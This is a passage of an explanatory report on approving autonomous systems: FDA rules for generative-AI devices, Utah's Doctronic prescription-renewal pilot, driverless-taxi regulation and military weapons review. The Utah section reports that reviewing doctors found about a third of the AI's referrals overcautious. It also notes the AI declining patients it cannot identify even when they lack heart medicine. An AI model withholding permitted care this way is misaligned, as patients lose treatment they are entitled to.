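IDx-DR takes four photographs and gives one of two answers, so a trial can measure how often it is right. A medical chatbot has no such fixed set of inputs and outputs. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

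Under the FDA's discussion paper, a device's ranking would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks lower than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, although both can be fully autonomous. Advice on changing an insulin dose also ranks high, though the software only provides information.

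The FDA is considering evaluating devices in a way that resembles how doctors qualify. A device would first take standard tests of its medical knowledge, safety and ability to cope with different patients. Agents would face extra tests of whether they plan within safe limits, recognise errors in their tools and stop for a person before taking an irreversible action. Developers would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device alongside normal care with its answers hidden. An agent that met the requirement to stop would be at Level 4 on the Feng scale whenever an action was irreversible.

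The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, argues that monitoring catches failures that no earlier study could predict. The trade would also save its clients money. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed a similar trade for some devices, but the agency has been reluctant to make it. The trade is reasonable when errors appear quickly and people can reverse them, but it is harder to defend when the first sign of a problem may be a death.

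Comments on the paper closed on October 19, 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging devices by independence and consequences but asks the FDA to refine the approach. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for device guidance in fiscal year 2027. Until the FDA issues that guidance, companies have to use the existing routes. In December 2025, UpDoc obtained clearance for a device in which a language model talks to patients, a fixed protocol governs the medical decisions, and a clinician supervises.

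### A heart-failure agent

The US government is also paying companies to build a more autonomous device. ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, runs ADVOCATE, a four-year, $62.7 million programme that seeks FDA authorisation for an AI agent that treats people with heart failure between visits to the doctor. Of the six teams ARPA-H has chosen, three (Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc) are building agents for patients and must apply to the FDA within 24 months of receiving their contracts. The agents are meant to write and change prescriptions, according to the American Hospital Association (2026). Even with FDA authorisation, state law might not allow software to prescribe.

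Heart failure is a demanding choice because patients need four kinds of medicine, and doctors raise the doses over months while checking blood pressure and kidney function. Atman Health (2026) acknowledges that one wrong adjustment can put a patient in hospital. Its agent uses a language model to talk to patients and read their records, but leaves treatment decisions to a separate program with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria. Updoc also has a rules system that checks every proposed action. These designs let reviewers trace a requirement through to a decision, though the language model could still misunderstand a patient and pass the wrong facts to the rules.

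A team at Stanford University is building a second AI system to monitor the agents after release and flag unsafe recommendations. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the agents' technical performance and clinical outcomes, so the evidence will not come only from the developers. But ARPA-H and the FDA belong to the same government department, and ARPA-H is working with the FDA on the rules for the kind of device it is funding. The laboratory's evaluation will be more convincing if it can publish results that are unwelcome to both agencies.

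Atman plans to apply for an investigational device exemption, the FDA's permission for a significant-risk study. Its agent would need approval from both the FDA and a review board before treating anyone in the trial.

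## An AI that renews prescriptions: Utah and the medical licensing model

Utah lets one AI system, made by the startup Doctronic, renew prescriptions despite the state's limits on who may prescribe. A doctor or other licensed prescriber must already have written the original prescription. The plan is for the AI eventually to send most renewals to the pharmacy without a doctor approving them first. In October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

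### A promise not to enforce the law

Utah lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions under a temporary exemption, not a licence. A 2024 state law allows the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to offer companies such exemptions, called "regulatory mitigation", so they can test products. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, all the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against Doctronic for unlawful practice as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The exemption lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and the AI office can end it at any time for any reason.

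The agreement expressly does not endorse or approve Doctronic's AI on the state's behalf. The AI therefore has permission to operate but no certification, since nobody has formally found that it meets a standard. Federal law still applies, and injured patients can still sue. Doctronic considers its AI part of medical practice, which states regulate, but some experts think it needs the FDA's permission. Doctronic's executives would not tell reporters whether they had asked for it, according to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

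The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot grant an exemption alone. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry has to take part. This resembles dual approval, but here both signatories belong to the same Department of Commerce.

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

A patient first proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, as well as about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

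The agreement lists 192 permitted products, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and vitamins, and excludes controlled substances. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. However, the memo proposes requiring test results for several drugs on the list, such as the blood thinner apixaban. It also proposes removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

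The AI has to hand a case to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is complicated or the request falls outside its guidelines. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. If the software cannot identify the patient or read the label, it declines to help and provides an email address. Declining is reasonably safe for a day or two, but not if the patient has run out of heart medicine.

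### How much a doctor checks

The agreement sets out three phases of review. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review between 5 and 10 per cent of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead puts the first threshold at 250 prescriptions for each class of drug, which would mean far more cases.

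State officials say the AI must show consistent safety before it moves to the next phase. The agreement lists what to measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark.

Suppose doctors found no serious error among all 1,250 patients. By the statistical rule applied earlier to EHang's flights, the true rate would probably be below about 1 in 400. At 10,000 renewals a month, a rate just under that limit would mean about 24 serious errors each month, and a 10 per cent sample would include two or three of them. That is enough to reveal a problem fairly quickly, but the other patients affected would already have received their medication.

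Doctronic reports to the state every month on the requests it accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with the AI, complaints, and any harm it has learned of. It may never hear about a patient who faints at home and calls their usual doctor. The company must also log every decision point, but the agreement does not require an outsider to verify the logs.

The agreement also does not require insurance, although it makes Doctronic cover claims against the state. The company has bought malpractice insurance, which holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Yet its terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memo proposed deleting the waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing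 board, lists changes to the terms and the removal of one drug among the improvements to the pilot.

### The first five months

Utah published early results in May 2026. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and sent 28 to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before deciding on the rest. They considered 19 of the 28 referrals appropriate and the other nine overcautious.

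A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate. This measure is generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate even if the other doctor disagreed. The state's slides include a more informative comparison, which found that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

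These figures are encouraging for a new system, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, a doctor reading its notes would not know about the fall either. The FAA and Boeing's board had a similar problem with MCAS. The state has since begun an independent review, which would be most useful if its doctors questioned some of the patients themselves.

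Agreement between doctors and software is also weak evidence of whether patients did well. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

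### The licensing board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned about the pilot after it had started. On April 20, 2026, eleven of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement, because a patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect. Without it, they said, patients could stay on outdated treatment for years.

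The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It also reminded the board that its role is advisory. Alan Smith, the board's chair, speaking for himself, told AP that the message had been "no, you don't have a say in it". The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the call for suspension, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

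The state's best argument, in the May memo, compares the AI with how renewals are handled in practice. Busy doctors approve batches of requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. The memo also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines. Current practice is the right comparison, since the board's letter describes renewals as they ought to be. But the memo concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing records matter most in chronic illness, which the pilot covers. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or book a free video appointment, but let them decline both.

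The board has gained some influence since then, and it now has an AI working group that discusses proposals with the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that the state announced in October. August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for pelvic-floor problems, and Nolla Health will prescribe acne treatments, including to patients who have not had them before. Clinicians will review the AI's work in the early phases of these pilots too.

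### How doctors earn approval

A doctor in an American hospital typically holds three separate approvals.

| Approval | Who grants it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A state licensing authority | Whether this person may practise medicine in the state |
| Specialty certification | A private body, such as the American Board of Internal Medicine | Whether this doctor has shown competence in one field |
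| Privileges | A hospital's governing board, advised by its medical staff | Whether this doctor may do particular kinds of work in this hospital |

To get a licence, a doctor must earn a medical degree, pass a series of national examinations and complete at least a year of supervised training. The licence is so broad that a dermatologist could legally perform heart surgery. Specialty certification takes several more years of training and another examination. It is voluntary, though many hospitals expect it.

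Hospital privileges keep a dermatologist out of the operating theatre. A hospital grants them for particular procedures, usually has colleagues observe a newcomer's first cases, and reviews each doctor's record every few years. It can withdraw privileges for one procedure and leave the rest in place.

A surgeon therefore needs both a government's permission and a hospital board's consent for ordinary work, year after year. This arrangement is a better precedent for dual approval of AI agents than the rules for medical devices, which mostly require a second approval only during experiments. The hospital board also adds its own evidence, because it can see what happens to the surgeon's patients.

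### Licensing an AI

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect already given a medical licence to a non-human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but he wants common standards for deciding when a system is ready to practise, as there are for doctors. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI count as a prescriber if both the FDA and the state authorised it.

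Utah's slides outline a licensing model as one of four long-term possibilities. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards. Doctronic's pilot already has some features of a licensing model, namely a narrow scope, supervised practice and an expiry date. It had no entrance examination. The company's application instead cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 per cent of the time. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care differs from renewing prescriptions.

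Examinations are also less informative about software. A person who can answer hard questions about kidney disease can almost certainly notice that a patient sounds confused, because people acquire these abilities together. An AI might pass the same examination but miss the confusion, or it might pass because the questions were in its training data. Supporters can reply that software is much easier to test on the job itself, since an examiner could give it 10,000 simulated renewals overnight, including rare drug interactions that a trainee might never meet. That is a good answer for a narrow task like renewing prescriptions, where the examiner knows roughly what to simulate, but it would not justify a licence as broad as a doctor's.

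A licensing authority also assumes that the doctor it examined will be much the same next month. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it first received. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and the agreement does not require a changed model to repeat the first phase of review. Software does not get tired or forgetful as doctors do, and it can be restored to an earlier version, but Utah has not fully used this advantage. A regulator could hold Doctronic's model to a change control plan like the ones the FDA approves.

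Licensing authorities have never had to deal with a practitioner that can be copied. A doctor who misremembers a drug interaction endangers their own patients, while an AI with the same gap could repeat the mistake for every patient who takes that combination. One correction can fix every copy of the AI, which isn't possible with doctors, but someone has to discover the error first. That may be difficult, because harm from a drug that a patient should have stopped taking may look like the illness getting worse. A cap on the number of patients would limit the damage in the meantime.

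Discipline is the weakest part of the analogy. The threat of losing their livelihood gives doctors a reason to be careful, but it can't influence a model. The state could punish the company, its medical director or the doctor named on the prescription, but Utah has promised not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company would bear the responsibility that a prescribing doctor normally does. The state can withdraw Doctronic's exemption without the long hearings that a doctor would get, which protects future patients well. But the company would also need to face losses large enough to make it careful beforehand, and a $200 cap on damages limits those losses.

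For an AI, hospital privileges are a more promising model than a general licence, because they cover named tasks in one place and the hospital can withdraw them one at a time. Utah has taken a step in this direction. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state signed agreements in October letting Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health test AI tools and report their findings. A hospital has its own records and doctors, so it need not rely on the developer's account of how a tool performs. But the hospital may itself be eager to adopt the tool. Intermountain's chief strategy officer, Dan Liljenquist, expects up to 40 per cent of today's healthcare providers to have retired by 2035, and sees AI as part of the solution.

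## Driverless vehicles: approval judged by results

Utah judges its prescribing AI largely by asking doctors whether they agree with it, but regulators of driverless taxis can count crashes. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports safety data from 249 million miles of autonomous driving, according to CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year* (2026). Driverless taxis are therefore a good place to look for results that might justify letting a machine work unsupervised.

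### Levels 4 and 5

SAE International, a standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, describes the upper levels in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Helps with the driving | Stays alert and ready to take over at all times |
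| 3 | Drives itself in specified conditions | Sits in the driver's seat and takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in specified conditions | Nothing |
| 5 | Does all the driving in all conditions | Nothing |

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in operating domain, meaning the places and conditions in which the car can drive itself. A Level 4 taxi might work only in certain parts of Phoenix and stay parked during a dust storm. A Level 5 car would have to drive itself on every road in all weather, and none exists yet.

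An examiner can test a Level 4 car against a list of roads and conditions, but no test programme can cover every road and condition. An AI agent confined to an operating envelope corresponds to a Level 4 car, even if it ranks at the top of a scale based only on what its user does.

### The Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has put most of its rules for driverless vehicles into one statute, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle only if it satisfies a "self-driving test", which requires that it can travel safely and legally while its own equipment controls it and nobody is watching the road ready to step in. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The authorisation must name the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passes, because a car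 might pass on dry motorways and fail in central London.

Every authorised vehicle must have a company behind it, the "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent. The regulator can therefore always hold a company to account for how the software drives.

The Act treats vehicles differently depending on whether someone aboard is in charge. If someone is, the car may require them to take over, but it has to give them enough time, keep driving safely in the meantime and handle the situation safely if they never respond. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* compares these cars to Level 3, and vehicles with no user in charge to Levels 4 and 5. The Act provides for a separate operator licence for journeys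 with nobody in charge, and the licence holder has to detect and respond to problems during the journey. A taxi firm that ignored stranded passengers could therefore lose its licence even if its cars drove perfectly.

The government also has to write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The average driver falls below this standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a car could crash less often than average and still not meet it. British law uses nearly the same phrase to define careless driving, which is driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver.

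After approval, the government must monitor how the vehicles perform, compare the results with the principles and publish its conclusions every year. It must also investigate incidents. The government can suspend or narrow a vehicle's authorisation after a single traffic offence, and can do so temporarily on suspicion while it investigates. It can also fine the company or order it to compensate other road users.

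Much of the safety evidence comes from the companies, so the Act makes it a crime for them to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold safety information it has required. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Insurance can't cover that penalty, as it covered the settlement for Boeing's directors. The government can make a company nominate a person who is responsible for its information, and that person is guilty too unless they took all reasonable precautions. The maximum rises to 14 years if a dangerous incident then kills or seriously injures someone, and honest information would have revealed a heightened risk of that kind of incident.

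### Progress by late 2026

The authorisation scheme is not yet running. The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves the safety principles, and the government opened a consultation on a draft only in June 2026, according to National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026). As of late September 2026, more consultation was expected that year and wider deployment from 2027, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

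Taxi and bus companies have an earlier route, a permit for automated passenger services. The government introduced the regulations for it in April 2026 (Department for Transport, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, 2026), but the route was still unused in September (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). That month, Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxis under ordinary minicab licences, which legally require a human driver. Waymo had hoped to start a full London service by September, but it has no permit, and its British launch is not expected until 2027 (Auto Express, *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*, 2026).

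A driverless service in London would need two approvals for routine operation. The national government grants the permit, but only if Transport for London, the city's transport authority, consents. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee wants the authority to consider whether the vehicles would delay buses, obstruct emergency services or exclude wheelchair users. In October the authority had not published its criteria or said when it would. Transport for London has concerns of its own, although both approving bodies are public authorities.

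Under government regulations from July 2026, companies may use words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" only for vehicles that are authorised or officially listed, according to the Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026). A similar rule for AI agents would stop vendors from advertising uncertified levels of autonomy.

### Cruise and the end of the video

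California has had driverless taxis for years, and two state agencies approve them. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers. In August 2026, the CPUC approved Waymo's passenger safety plan for areas where the DMV had already approved its driving (CPUC, 2026). Waymo had added details about keeping unaccompanied children out of its cars.

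In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2 a human driver in the city hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, which probably injured her further, as Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger note in *Rise of the machines* (2026).

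The taxi's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car dragged her while carrying out its safe response, which was to move out of traffic. Hsu and colleagues require agents at T4 to have a tested safe state, but a safe state protects people only if the system correctly identifies what has just happened.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and did not point out the dragging, although they knew about it. According to the DMV, the video Cruise played ended when the car first stopped. The department heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to do so, but that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it.

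On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without drivers. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The utilities commission also suspended the company's passenger permit. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal authorities that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

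Cruise's approval therefore depended on candour as well as safety, because California can suspend a permit for misrepresentation even if the cars are safe. The DMV cited both reasons, so nobody can tell whether it would have suspended a company that had described the dragging at the first meeting. But a regulator cannot observe every trip, so it has to rely on the operator's account of what happened. Once it finds that account incomplete, it has reason to doubt the company's earlier reports too.

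In Britain, an operator that misled the regulator in this way could be prosecuted for the five-year offence. The 14-year offence would not apply to the San Francisco injury, because the woman was hurt before anyone misled the DMV. It could apply if a second car dragged someone while the regulator was still unaware of the risk.

### Waymo's record

The latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel, up to the end of January 2025. It compares their crash rates with those of human drivers, using police-reported crashes matched by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer crashes between vehicles at intersections that caused a reported injury (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent) and 91 per cent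 fewer intersection crashes that set off an airbag (76 to 98 per cent). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common, though the data might not reveal a modest increase in a rare type.

Waymo's own researchers led that study, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh and colleagues, who work for the insurers' institute, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people don't report about half of their crashes. To make the comparison fair, the researchers read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles, or about 1.3 per million miles. That was 68 per cent lower than the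 rate for human drivers in the same areas, which was about 4 per million miles.

Results varied widely between cities. According to IIHS, Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though the sample was small. A certificate that relied on the average across cities would overstate the evidence for San Francisco.

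Insurance claims also favour Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids. The second comparison makes it less likely that Waymo's advantage comes merely from having newer cars.

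This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on the streets in the studies. It shows little about other companies' cars, because no federal rule makes those companies publish their mileage and most do not. The crash reports also have gaps. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the companies' written accounts with the boxes they had ticked on the same forms. When an airbag had gone off, at least 18 per cent of the written accounts did not mention it. The companies had disclosed it elsewhere on the form, so they were not hiding it, but a researcher who relied on the written accounts would underestimate how serious the crashes were.

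### Construction zones

Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways in 2025. Its driverless cars had not used freeways in the years Teoh and colleagues covered, so their study includes no driverless freeway miles.

In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closures into freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. The company paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to correct the software, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On November 5, three Waymos entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's DMV banned driverless Waymos from all of the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo suspended its freeway service in other states. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from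 driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo still drives on California's ordinary streets.

Waymo said the recent construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but the DMV looked at how the cars had completed their trips and concluded that they were an imminent hazard to people working in those zones. A regulator that counted only injuries would have recorded the incidents as successes. Anyone who supervises AI agents by mission outcomes would likewise need to be free to act on near misses.

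The incidents also show that a good safety record transfers poorly to a new setting. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that comparing crashes per mile is not enough, because the result holds only for the roads and conditions in the data. Britain's draft principles similarly require comparisons with human drivers to use data from comparable places and represent British conditions, so Waymo's millions of miles in Phoenix would be weaker evidence of its safety in London.

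The DMV's response was well designed. Within a week, it barred Waymo from freeways but let the company's other driving continue. Waymo's first fix had not worked, so the company must now show the DMV evidence that its corrections work before it can return to freeways.

### Three divided by *n*

Waymo collected most of its evidence after regulators had let it operate. The rule applied earlier to EHang's flights can be used to check whether a company could prove as much beforehand. A system that fails once in 100 trials on average has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 in a row (0.99 to the power of 300). So if a system passes 300 trials without a failure, an examiner can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

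If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, its highest plausible failure rate *p* solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the system stays the same throughout.

In 2023 the United States had about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles.

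| What the company wants to show | Highest acceptable rate | Driving or flying needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No deadlier than American roads | 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles | About 240 million miles |
| Half as deadly | 0.63 deaths per 100 million miles | About 480 million miles |
| Meets the airliner limit for a catastrophic failure | 1 per billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

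A thousand aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to reach 3 billion hours.

The reports that Teoh and colleagues studied included no fatal crashes. But by the rule of three, 50 million miles without a death exclude only rates above 6 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the national average. Human drivers at the average rate would be expected to cause less than one death over the same distance, so the absence of deaths is almost no evidence that Waymo is safer. Crashes of all kinds are much more informative. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 200 police-reportable crashes. It had 64, and the difference is far too large to be luck.

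Waymo has now driven more than 240 million miles, but its record includes a death. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but a fair comparison has to count such deaths the same way for Waymo and human drivers. One death raises the requirement from 240 million to about 380 million miles. Waymo has also changed its software repeatedly and is adding a new vehicle, the Ojai, so the same system did not drive all those miles. A developer that replaces its model every few months may never collect enough evidence about any one version.

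### Before approval and after it

Tests before approval can rule out common failures. If a company staged 3,000 different freeway construction zones and its cars handled every one, an examiner could be fairly confident that the cars would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such zones. Staging is practical because the company does not have to drive hundreds of miles to find each zone. But the tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to stage. CBS News lists other situations that have caused problems for Waymo's cars, including flooded streets, stopped school buses, a power cut and the traffic around a fireworks display.

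No affordable test can show beforehand that disasters are rare enough, but a regulator can limit the harm while it finds out by starting with a small fleet. A hundred taxis each driving 50,000 miles a year would cover 5 million miles. If they were five times as deadly as the national average, they would kill about one person every three years. Ten thousand such taxis would kill more than 30 people a year. Evidence about deaths accumulates very slowly with a small fleet, so the regulator has to rely mainly on minor crashes and near misses to decide when to expand it. Operators report many of these themselves, which is another reason to punish concealment severely.

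Legal scholars have begun to borrow from this system for AI agents. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* uses the British Act to show how an autonomy scale could help decide who is liable for an agent's actions. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, are more doubtful. They note that rules for machines such as self-driving cars are specific to one activity, while agents are general-purpose and choose how to reach a goal. They also expect that supervision after the fact will stop working for managing the risks.

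The parts of the Act that concern people should transfer fairly well to AI agents. A law could require a responsible company, a licensed operator and honest reporting for an agent that handles invoices as easily as for a driverless taxi. Judging an agent by statistics is harder. A taxi repeats much the same task millions of times, so its past trips are a reasonable guide to the next one. An agent that gets a different mission every week may never build up a comparable record, and even a thousand successes might be a poor guide to its next mission.

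## Autonomous weapons: senior review in the US Defense Department

A weapon can't build up a record the way a driverless taxi can, because it may see little use before a war, and then an enemy will try to fool it. The US Defense Department therefore relies on tests and on a rule about who has to approve what. That rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Most weapons need only the usual approvals for military equipment. A weapon that can choose its own targets generally also needs three senior officials to approve it twice.

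### Who picks the target

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does, not by how advanced the technology is. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may track them, suggest which to hit first and time the shot. Many homing missiles are semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further intervention once someone has activated it.

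Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. They still count as autonomous because they can attack without that person's input. They come close to the observer level on the Feng scale.

Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over a battlefield and attacks any rocket launcher of a certain model. This drone is autonomous because a model of launcher does not count as a specific group, though a particular formation of launchers would. If an operator had to pick out each launcher on a screen, the drone would be semi-autonomous. A weapon with an autonomous mode must go through the review for approval even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode.

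### Two reviews

The Army would need approval before formal development, which starts once the early design work is finished, and again before fielding, which means operational use rather than tests and exercises. Both times, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve at the first review, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment at the second. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists from the department supports these officials.

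| Subject | What reviewers verify before development | What reviewers verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment over the use of force | The controls, training and doctrine have been shown to allow this |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
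| Stopping | The weapon is designed to finish within the intended time and area, or else to break off or ask an operator | Operators have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |
| Changes in use | No separate requirement | Someone is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures |

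The first review covers mostly designs and plans, and the second mostly results. An early review is sensible because the Army can change how its drone selects targets far more cheaply before building it. The autonomy certificate that Feng and colleagues propose has no equivalent of the first review, because their process begins with a working agent.

Approval is also limited in scope. If the Army had approval to use its drone in open desert and then wanted to use it in a city, or to attack trucks as well, it would probably have to go through both reviews again. The same applies to substantial changes in the algorithms or in the countermeasures expected from an enemy. As with minor updates to AI agents, a lot depends on who decides which changes are substantial. The services submit their own weapons for review, and unless someone asks, the working group doesn't advise on whether a weapon needs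 one.

### Judgment, failure and the off-switch

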